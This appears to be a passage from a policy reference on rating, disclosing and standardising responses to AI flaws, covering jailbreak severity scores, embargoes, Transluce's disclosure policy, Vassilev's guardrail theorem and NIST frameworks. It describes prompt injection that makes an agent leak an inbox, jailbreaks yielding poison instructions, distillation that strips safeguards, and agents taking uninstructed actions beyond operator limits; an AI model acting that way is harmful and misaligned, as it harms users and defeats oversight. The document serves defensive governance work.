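Mozilla's 0DIN has its own score for jailbreaks, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It runs from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects for which the technique works. Fidelity is the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works for three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

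This formula is fairly easy to apply consistently, since three of its four terms are counts. But it leaves out how much the answers would help an attacker. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject, but on only one of the ten models, would score 6.65, which is lower than 0DIN's example, even if that model were the most capable in the world. The score suits 0DIN, which buys flaws in many companies' products and wants to know how widely a technique works, but it would be a poor guide for a government deciding whether to restrict a single model.

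OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), aimed mainly at AI agents. It starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features that can make a flaw in an agent worse, such as how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use and what it remembers. This works well for the hijacked agent, because an assistant that can transfer money can do more damage than one that can only read email, even if both have the same underlying flaw. AIVSS is less suitable for a jailbreak that produces a dangerous recipe, because the initial CVSS score would be zero.

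### Would two raters agree?

Raters already disagree about flaws in ordinary software. The NVD scored an old curl bug at 9.8 and later lowered the score to 3.3. The hijacked agent's score also depends on the rater's judgment. If a rater decides that sending an email in the user's name is a slight loss of integrity, the score rises from 6.5 to 7.1 and the severity from medium to high. If the rater also decides that the user's mailbox is a separate component from the agent, the score rises to 8.2. If we include the 5.3 for an unreliable attack, competent raters could defend scores from 5.3 to 8.2.

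CVSS makes such disagreements easy to find because raters publish their eight choices with the score. Anyone who disputes a choice can change it and recalculate the score. Developers could likewise publish their scores on the four jailbreak axes without revealing how the jailbreak works.

Agreement will probably be harder to reach for jailbreaks because the rating depends so much on capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Amazon's report produced no gain, which would make it CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. A rater who thought Fable 5 found the vulnerabilities a little faster than other models might give the gain one point instead. The rater would then add the scores for breadth, ease and discoverability, and a simple technique that worked on several vulnerabilities could score high on all three. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore raise the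 rating by more than one level.

Testing the Forum's framework against different jailbreaks will show whether its members find the ratings sensible, but not whether another team would reach the same ones. The Forum would also need to compare independent ratings to learn that. The best test would be to have several teams, some from outside the companies, rate the same few dozen jailbreaks without consulting each other.

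### Who should own the scale

AI developers have good reasons to help write a severity scale. They see attempted attacks that nobody else sees, and they can run the strongest models without safeguards to measure what capabilities a jailbreak might unlock. But they also benefit from low ratings. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would usually be the first to score a jailbreak of its own model, and the draft names no one to hear objections. The rule against lowering a calculated level only partly limits this conflict of interest, because a developer could still choose low scores on the axes used to calculate it.

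Their conflicts of interest could bias ratings in different directions. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, reported the jailbreak, helped to review it and joined the work on the scale. A rival might want a high rating for a jailbreak of another company's model, but would later have to accept the same standard for its own models.

Suppliers also take part in FIRST, which maintains CVSS, so supplier involvement alone doesn't discredit a scale. But FIRST's members include many organisations that have to defend themselves against vulnerabilities, while the Forum represents the companies whose products people would be rating. Developers could reasonably supply the evidence, while a body with members from outside the industry controls the definitions and settles disputes. CAISI could do some of the testing, since Anthropic has promised government partners early access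 to its most capable models and their safeguards. But CAISI belongs to the department that negotiated over Fable 5, so it would not be a neutral judge of whether the department's next order was justified.

A severity scale also doesn't help when a report gets only an automated reply, as happened with the jailbreak report to xAI that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Anthropic says it is creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

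### Failures without an attacker

Scored with CVSS 3.1 and Anthropic's draft, the five cases from the start of this reference come out as follows.

| Failure | CVSS 3.1 base score | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent leak an inbox | About 6.5 | Poor fit, since the draft rates what a model helps its user to do |
| Model reveals a private phone number | About 5.3 | CJS-0 |
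| Jailbreak produces poison instructions | 0 | Outside the scale, though similar axes could work |
| CV ranker marks down an ethnic group | 0 | CJS-0 |
| Chatbot praises a user for stopping medication | 0 | CJS-0 |

The CV ranker and the chatbot score zero because both scales measure what an attacker can do, and neither failure has an attacker. These failures could still be harmful, but people may mistake the zeros for low severity ratings, particularly if a developer ranks all its open problems by score and works down the list.

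According to Kumari, Microsoft believes that severity should depend on consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, rather than on the jailbreak technique. The same principle could cover the other failures. For the chatbot, severity might depend on how many people received such advice, how ill they could become and whether they could recover. For the CV ranker, it might depend on how many applicants lost a fair chance and how much they needed the job.

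People could measure some of the harm a flaw causes, but they would still have to decide how one death compares with 10,000 unfair rejections. CVSS also contains value judgements. Its formula gives equal weight to confidentiality, integrity and availability, although a hospital may be able to survive a leak more easily than a day without its records. Security teams accept this because the score is only a starting point that they can adjust for their own systems, whereas a job applicant can't adjust a developer's rating of bias.

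### From a rating to a government order

CISA's directive gives ratings legal force. An agency has to rate each flaw on the four factors, and the rating determines the deadline. Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. Within a week of the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, announced that its matching rules would become mandatory by the same date. CISA also told agencies to check that their contractors' terms allow the agencies to comply. So a judgement such as whether an attacker can automate an exploit now affects private companies that the directive doesn't formally cover.

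The rule still leaves some room for local circumstances, because each agency knows which of its own systems are exposed and the order applies to repairs on those systems. The export controls on Fable 5, by contrast, applied to the supplier and in practice cut off every customer, including people using the model to write harmless code.

Anthropic also plans to tie its actions to severity ratings. It has promised to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to notify the government quickly about significant ones. It wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A government could easily build on these plans by requiring developers to suspend any model with an unrepaired jailbreak rated CJS-4.

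Such a threshold would be more predictable than the order of 12 June, and a developer could challenge its use by disputing a particular score. But it would put pressure on the raters. A developer close to the threshold would gain a lot from finding one more weak model that could do the same task. An official who wanted to restrict a model could use the draft's open-ended discretion, which allows raising a level but not lowering it. CISA's directive avoids some of this pressure because an agency that rates a flaw too high only gives itself extra work. With a jailbreak, one disputed point for capability gain could decide whether millions of people keep access to a model.

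## Notifying developers, repairing and publishing

A severity rating helps a supplier decide how fast to work, but it doesn't settle how long a flaw should stay secret or what the public should hear afterwards. Software security has well-established rules for both, but they rest on three assumptions that can each fail when the flaw is in an AI model: that the supplier can finish a repair, that somebody can work out which other products share the flaw, and that users will install the repair.

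### From private notice to joint publication

Two international standards describe the supplier's part in coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147, or ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2020) in its European edition, covers dealings with outsiders: how a supplier receives reports and publishes advice. ISO/IEC 30111, or ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the work inside the company between those two points. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the same process and adds the stages that the supplier doesn't control. Together they describe a sequence like this:

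1. **Notice.** The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier or to a coordinator. The supplier should have a single entry point, usually an email address or a web form.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The supplier confirms that it has the report, checks whether the flaw is real, and passes the report to the division responsible for the product.
3. **Embargo.** The two sides agree on a publication date, and the supplier shares the details only with people who need them.
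4. **Repair.** The supplier develops and tests a patch, or a workaround if it has no patch. The finder may check that it works.
5. **Joint publication.** The supplier, the finder and any coordinator publish advisories, which describe the affected products, the impact and the remedy.
6. **Deployment.** Users install the repair.

These ISO/IEC standards give suppliers a lot of freedom. The only required element of a disclosure policy is a preferred contact method, and a timeline is optional. ISO/IEC marked the handling standard for revision in September 2025, so the next edition could address AI models.

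### Why there is a deadline

A finder can do little to make a slow supplier repair a flaw except publish it. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish reported vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day limit but allows exceptions. CERT/CC will usually publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, but in its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to force a repair.

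A deadline also limits how long people rely on a flaw staying secret when others may already know about it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that attackers and others who notice the flaw are not party to the agreement to keep it secret. In 2026, for example, the security firm Calif found a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, with the help of an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Such coincidences will probably become more common as AI tools improve, which is a reason for shorter embargoes.

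The best-known measurement of how publication affects suppliers comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly suppliers patched flaws before and after public disclosure. Disclosure made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a supplier had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be patched in about 69 days. After disclosure, at 2.5% a day, that would take about 27 days.

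The study by Arora and colleagues was observational, so nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the study's data went unpatched, and the curve seemed to contradict the belief that publicity speeds up repair. But the curve doesn't adjust for severity, so it can mislead if people tend to publish minor flaws and report serious ones privately, because suppliers patch serious flaws faster anyway. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity in their model, which reduces this problem, but the size of their estimate still depends on the model.

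The data are also from the early 2000s. Faster patches don't always make users safer, because attackers can exploit a published flaw until the patch arrives.

### When many suppliers share a flaw

Disclosure is harder when a flaw affects many companies. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* applies the two ISO/IEC standards to such cases. It distinguishes between suppliers that coordinate the response, suppliers that provide mitigations, and suppliers that depend on someone else's faulty component.

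CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that direct communication between all the parties doesn't scale. Eleven parties who all talk to each other need 55 separate channels, but only 11 if everyone goes through a coordinator. Secrecy also gets harder as the number of parties grows. If each party has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with ten parties and 64% with fifty.

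If CERT/CC accepts a case, it contacts the supplier, helps develop and test patches where necessary, and helps notify other suppliers whose products contain the faulty one. It gives early warning to people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including suppliers whose products are unaffected. If a supplier disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the supplier's statement alongside its own. It can also give neutral advice when the finder and the supplier disagree about the publication date.

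Suppliers may face more pressure to patch a flaw when other suppliers have it too. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that the time a supplier took to patch depended on how many others had the same flaw, including companies in different markets.

OpenAI proposed a staged version of this process in October 2026, after a two-month response to the PHP flaws. The software's maintainers first build a fix with the people who found the flaw, and use AI models to look for ways around it. They next tell organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, then governments and a wider group of operators. They tell the public when the patch is ready. According to Zorz, the maintainers decide who gets early access by weighing an organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. OpenAI has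 not specified how long each stage should last.

### Repairs that reduce a failure without removing it

A developer that confirms a failure in its model usually has three ways to respond. For the chatbot that praised a user for stopping their medication, the developer could change the system instructions to tell the model to suggest speaking to a doctor. This takes minutes, but the model may not follow the instruction in a long or unusual conversation. The developer could instead add a classifier that catches such replies, which would also block some harmless ones. Or it could retrain the model on better answers, which is slower and may change how the model behaves on other subjects. All three make the failure rarer, as Anthropic's new classifier did with the Fable 5 jailbreak, but none lets the developer prove that it is gone.

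Some AI products can be repaired more reliably by changing the system around the model. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, distinguishes the model, whose failures are hard to predict, from the environment and tools around it, where developers can set fixed limits. An agent is especially risky if it can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send messages to the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the agent from forwarding a user's inbox to a stranger, even if hidden text still fooled the model. It would also make the agent less useful.

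Jailbreaks usually have nothing comparable that a developer can remove. Google argues that fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both could be right, because a developer may be able to block a known class quickly without knowing how to prevent the next one. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested, so blocking one often leaves many others available.

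### What Vassilev's theorem proves

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that a fixed set of guardrails can't protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents all of a system's guardrails as a checker, C. For a statement T and a proposed proof p, C(T, p) equals 1 only if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T, concerning forbidden prompts, for which C(T, p) ≠ 1 whatever p is. The argument has four steps:

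1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces a longer one.
2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many computer programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So there must be forbidden prompts that only a program longer than n bits can print.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about some particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that one, and print it.
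4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it has printed a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact.

The theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A second theorem covers real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text. It assumes that the system has far fewer rules than there are possible hostile prompts. In principle someone could check every prompt that fits in a real system, but Vassilev notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to do so.

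NIST concludes that some prompt will always defeat the guardrails, which goes further than the proof. The proof shows that the checker can't verify how long a program must be to print a prompt, not that it can't verify whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also blocks the prompts in the proof by definition. Concluding that a jailbreak would succeed requires assuming that guardrails stop only what they can prove to be harmful, and that harmfulness can be just as hard to prove as program length. A system that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would let no jailbreak through.

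Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev also argues, less formally, that a finite set of rules can't anticipate all the ambiguity of human language, and cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Even if every useful model has some jailbreak, the theorem doesn't show how many there are, how hard they are to find, or how an attacker could find them.

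Vassilev recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is for finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have. This ongoing work affects what "repaired" should mean at the end of an embargo. CERT/CC describes disclosure as finished when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. For a jailbreak, a developer could instead report how often the attack worked before and after the change, and when the developer will test again.

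### One flaw in several companies' models

The same jailbreak may work on models from rival companies even if they share no component, so someone has to try it on each model to learn which are affected. The finder may lack the accounts or permission to do this.

NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another company's system soon after. A developer that repairs its own model and then publishes the details could therefore endanger its competitors' users. A common embargo is safer, but it has to last until the slowest company is ready. One developer might need a day to update a classifier, while another might have no team to read the report.

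Confidentiality agreements can make it harder to notify every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties don't clearly allow someone who finds a jailbreak to warn another developer. If so, the jailbreaks that affect the most models would be the hardest to report to everyone who needs to know.

### Models that nobody can recall

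Vulnerable copies of Log4j will stay in use for years, but any administrator who wants to replace one can do so. When an AI model's weights are public, however, the person who would have to install a safer version may be the attacker, and someone who wants the model's help with a weapon has no reason to switch to a version that refuses.

An embargo on such a flaw has no obvious end, since no repair will reach the copies that matter. Publishing the method would mainly help people who want to misuse the model. Keeping the flaw secret leaves honest companies that build on the model unaware of it. A finder could publish only a general description and privately warn those companies and the platforms that host the model. They can then add their own filters.

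Safeguards can also disappear without a jailbreak. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, describes how a company can train a "student" model on the answers of a more capable one. The student gains many of that model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the company then publishes the student's weights, repairing the original model does not fix the student.

The case for publication is stronger for flaws that don't help attackers. If a downloadable CV-ranking model marks down applicants from an ethnic group, employers can stop using it as soon as they know, and rejected applicants can ask which system assessed them.

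### Transluce's answer

Transluce, the non-profit lab that tests AI models, deals with these differences by sorting flaws into two categories. Under the policy it published in August 2026, Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable
- malicious people could gain meaningful help from it and cause concrete harm in the near term
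- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

For most traditional security flaws and the small minority of safeguard weaknesses that are most severe, such as universal jailbreaks, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It can wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making an honest effort to repair the flaw. If Transluce believes the flaw also affects other companies' models, it may tell those companies too.

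All other flaws are behavioural, including flattery, manipulation and poor handling of mental health. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to complete it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The last question calls for the most important departure from software practice. An embargo protects users from attackers who don't yet know about a flaw. In the case of the chatbot that praised a user for stopping their medication, there is no attacker to hide the flaw from. A 60-day embargo would leave users and their families without a warning for two more months, when they could have been choosing a safer product. Advance notice still has some value, because the developer might spot a mistake in the test or correct the behaviour before more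 people rely on it, but a few days would usually be enough.

The condition that a fix be feasible creates a problem because a universal jailbreak, which Transluce names as an example of a security vulnerability, may have no specific fix. Under a strict reading, advance notice would be optional for the most dangerous unfixable flaws. A separate exception partly solves this by letting Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for models with public weights.

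Transluce may also hold back some of the prompts it used, even from the developer. If a developer had all of them, it could train the model to refuse those exact prompts, and Transluce could no longer tell whether the underlying flaw was gone. Finders of software flaws rarely need this precaution, because a supplier can repair the faulty code directly.

The policy gives Transluce a large part in impact governance. Transluce decides what people widely agree is undesirable and whether publicity would protect them, and the policy provides no way to appeal these decisions. Transluce can at least be open about its criteria, and a developer that disagrees can respond publicly.

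### The argument that jailbreak disclosure is broken

Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. In August 2026 the two argued that people who find jailbreaks often have no good way to report them. Many developers offer no official channel. Participants in private bounties may have to stay silent indefinitely, even after the flaw is repaired. Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though a successful jailbreak embarrasses them.

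One suggestion is that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. The evidence offered for this is indirect. OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, and later retreated from that position. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it doesn't show that any developer ignored a report because of it.

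Their remedy begins with four changes that developers could make now:

1. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally allow an appeal to an independent expert.
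3. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
4. Developers should routinely share data on jailbreaks and on the defences that work.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would then help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers support, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

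Developers have a reasonable case for some of the secrecy. Full details of a biological jailbreak don't become safe to publish after 45 or 60 days if the repair is incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so their proposed agreements still cover full prompts. Even a general description carries some risk. CERT/CC advises people not to "tease" a flaw, because a skilled person who knows roughly where to look can often find it.

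Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a more open arrangement is possible. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of government pressure over Fable 5, and they want similar channels for biological and other risks. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework has since partly met their request for common criteria, but only for hacking.

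### Who could coordinate

CERT/CC has the most relevant experience. It is used to handling flaws that competing suppliers share, doesn't sell AI models, and already receives FLARE-AI reports through its VINCE platform. But it would need new expertise to judge a biological jailbreak, and access to many companies' models to find out which ones a flaw affects. It also reserves the right to decline cases, so it couldn't guarantee that it would take every report. Its 45-day disclosure rule would need an exception for dangerous flaws that have no complete repair.

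The Frontier Model Forum can already reach several of the developers that matter most. Its six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that strengthening such channels would be faster than building new institutions. He has an interest in that view, but trust between competitors does take time to build. He also asked for clearer guidance on what competition law allows companies to share.

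The Forum's arrangement is private and voluntary, and its members don't include SpaceXAI or the Chinese companies that publish some of the most capable open models. A finder outside the industry can't count on the arrangement to pass on a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it, which would help outsiders judge whether it works.

The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered, not flaws in AI models. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. It checks reports, removes duplicates and sends validated findings to the companies that need them. According to Mondaq, it discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE and doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes.

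Gold Eagle's methods for sorting large numbers of reports could help sort jailbreak reports, particularly near-identical ones. But developers might not want to share jailbreaks with a body run partly by the Department of War. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to any military or intelligence service, and foreign developers might not believe that Gold Eagle would use it only for defence. American developers might also hesitate to share them, after the government responded to one jailbreak report by restricting Fable 5.

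It would probably work for CERT/CC to receive the reports and set the embargo, while outside specialists test the affected models and the Forum helps reach its members quickly. Developers could help pay for the testing if they had no control over which findings CERT/CC published. Most behavioural flaws would need a different route, because a coordinator that specialises in keeping flaws secret has little to offer when the public would benefit from hearing about them immediately.

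## How standards bodies turn shared practice into rules

CERT/CC's 45-day limit and Transluce's 60-day limit are each one organisation's policy, and nobody else has to adopt them. Once a standards body writes down a practice, a customer can put it in a contract and a regulator can refer to it in an order. NIST writes guidance but can't punish anyone who ignores it. National standards organisations vote on the international standards that ISO and IEC publish, including the two on vulnerability disclosure and handling. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, where following a standard can count as evidence of obeying the law.

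### How NIST writes a framework

NIST modeled much of its later work on its Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST published a request for information, held five workshops, released a preliminary draft for comment in October and published the first version in February 2014. Version 2.0, finished in 2024, has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

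Under each function, NIST lists outcomes, such as having an inventory of the organisation's software, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them. An organisation records which outcomes it achieves now (its current profile) and which it wants to achieve (its target profile), then works to close the gap. NIST doesn't set the target, so a hospital and a bakery can both use the framework properly and end up with very different security.

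NIST also writes profiles for whole sectors or technologies. Its draft Cyber AI Profile adds priorities for AI to the Cybersecurity Framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST called the first version an "initial preliminary draft" and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held a workshop on the draft two weeks before the deadline.

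Comment periods are short compared with drafting. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) gave the public about six weeks to respond to a revised guide on technology risk. In January 2024, NIST asked for early comments on its security handbook for managers, but it didn't publish a draft until October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026). That was the handbook's first revision in 20 years.

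### Does the Cybersecurity Framework work?

Even counting the organisations that use the framework is hard. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the responsible agencies had measured adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. *Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework*, a systematic review of studies published between 2015 and 2024, found that the framework was widely recognised but unevenly adopted. Large organisations did well at protecting systems and detecting attacks, while smaller ones often lacked the resources to implement it.

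There is less evidence about whether the framework prevents attacks, and the review notes gaps in the empirical research. Organisations that adopt it are probably larger and better funded than those that don't, so a comparison of the two groups' break-in rates would partly reflect their budgets. Each adopter also chooses its own target, so there is no single version of the framework to test. Even good evidence that a particular security measure works wouldn't show that the framework leads organisations to adopt that measure.

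### What the AI framework contains

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* came out in January 2023, after a request for information, several drafts and multiple workshops. It is also voluntary, but it covers risks to individuals and society as well as to the organisation using it. It has four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture.
- **Map** means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
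- **Measure** means testing for those risks and keeping track of them.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, and responding to them.

The framework does more for people outside the organisation than most security standards do. It recommends that organisations collect feedback from outside the team that built the system, and give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results. It also recommends telling those communities about incidents and errors.

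In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework, listing 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Incident disclosure is one of the profile's four main themes. NIST observed that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and recommended recording incidents and sharing information about them. But neither the framework nor the profile sets an embargo, a deadline for repairs or a safe harbour for the person who found the flaw. Developers would have to take those from software practice or invent their own.

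### One biased hiring model, four functions

Suppose a company sells the CV ranker that marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and wants to follow the framework.

| Function | What the company should do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Make someone responsible for the risk, and understand the legal requirements | Whether that person can stop sales |
| Map | Identify the applicants affected, and set a tolerance for risk | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap to accept |
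| Measure | Test for bias, document the results, and let applicants report problems | Which measure of fairness to use, and who sees the results |
| Manage | Decide whether to keep using the system, respond to the flaw, and tell those affected | Whether to retrain or withdraw it, and whether to reconsider rejected applicants |

If a large enough test confirms that the model shortlists 30% of one group and 24% of the other when their CVs are comparable, the company has to decide whether a gap of six percentage points is too much. NIST states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance.

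The company might use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. Here 24 divided by 30 is exactly 80%, so the model just passes, although the agencies also said that smaller gaps could count as evidence. The company could document the result and keep selling the model while a more cautious competitor withdrew an identical one, and both would have followed the framework.

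The framework therefore helps most with technical discovery. It raises the chance that somebody looks for the bias, records it and has a duty to respond. But it lets a company that earns money from the model decide how much unfairness is acceptable, which is the central question of impact governance.

### What NIST is doing now

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. NIST says that the framework "is being revised" but has not replaced the 2023 version. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an online guide for risk managers, reports that the framework's four functions remain intact. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

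According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's centre for AI testing and standards, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In February 2026, before the name changed, the centre began an initiative on standards for AI agents. The online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026) describes it as the first US government programme aimed specifically at agents' security and ability to work together. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate NIST programme that grades models on data developers don't have.

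NIST's most relevant work for AI flaws is on incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026, and NIST now plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes two possible parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The agent that leaked an inbox would fall under Part A, and the chatbot that praised a user for stopping their medication would fall under Part B. NIST is more certain about Part A, which can build on decades of security practice.

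According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants also raised the problem of reproducing AI failures and wanted contracts to state more clearly when a vendor must notify its customers.

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They centre on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by an attacker's hidden text count as instructed, so they are not in themselves control incidents. An agent that forwarded an inbox on its own initiative would therefore meet the definition, while one that did so because of instructions on a web page would not, even though the inbox's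 owner would suffer the same loss.

The voluntary practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA include testing controls before use, drills, severity scoring, channels for outside reports and independent audits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that senior leaders should let a training run start only if they are satisfied with the risk. As with the biased CV ranker, the agencies don't set the acceptable level of risk.

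In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's practices are written for AI labs. Four labs had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices are mostly not written for them. Mitiga sells security services to such companies, but the criticism is fair. NIST wrote the practices with feedback from a consortium group on agent capabilities and containment. People who might be harmed by an agent would probably have asked for different things, such as a deadline for telling them.

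### How voluntary text becomes binding

NIST's documents often gain force because someone with more authority refers to them. The simplest way is to order government agencies to use them. In May 2017, President Trump required federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which had been voluntary for everyone until then.

In September 2020, CISA similarly ordered federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy within 180 days. Most had none at the time. Each policy had to list the systems that outsiders could test, promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, and let finders report anonymously. Within two years, it had to cover every system the agency had on the internet. The order thus made practices that companies had developed voluntarily compulsory across much of the government. An equivalent order for AI flaws would be harder to carry out,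 because agencies mostly use models that outside companies run, and agencies can't repair those models.

Purchasing rules extend these duties to private companies. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must meet a NIST security standard as a condition of their contracts. A 2020 law on internet-connected devices required NIST to write disclosure guidelines in line with the two ISO/IEC standards, and restricted agencies' purchases of devices that would prevent the agencies from complying. Suppliers can still ignore the guidelines, but they may lose government customers.

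Some statutes reward compliance instead. Since 2018, an Ohio company that reasonably follows the Cybersecurity Framework or a similar standard has had a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can change the requirements for this protection without a vote in Texas. The law also protects a company that discovers a violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing, which gives developers a good reason to accept reports.

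A document can also gain force while remaining voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST calls voluntary, could become the benchmark that regulators, agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took enough care. A company that ignored the profile would then have to explain why.

### Europe's harmonised standards

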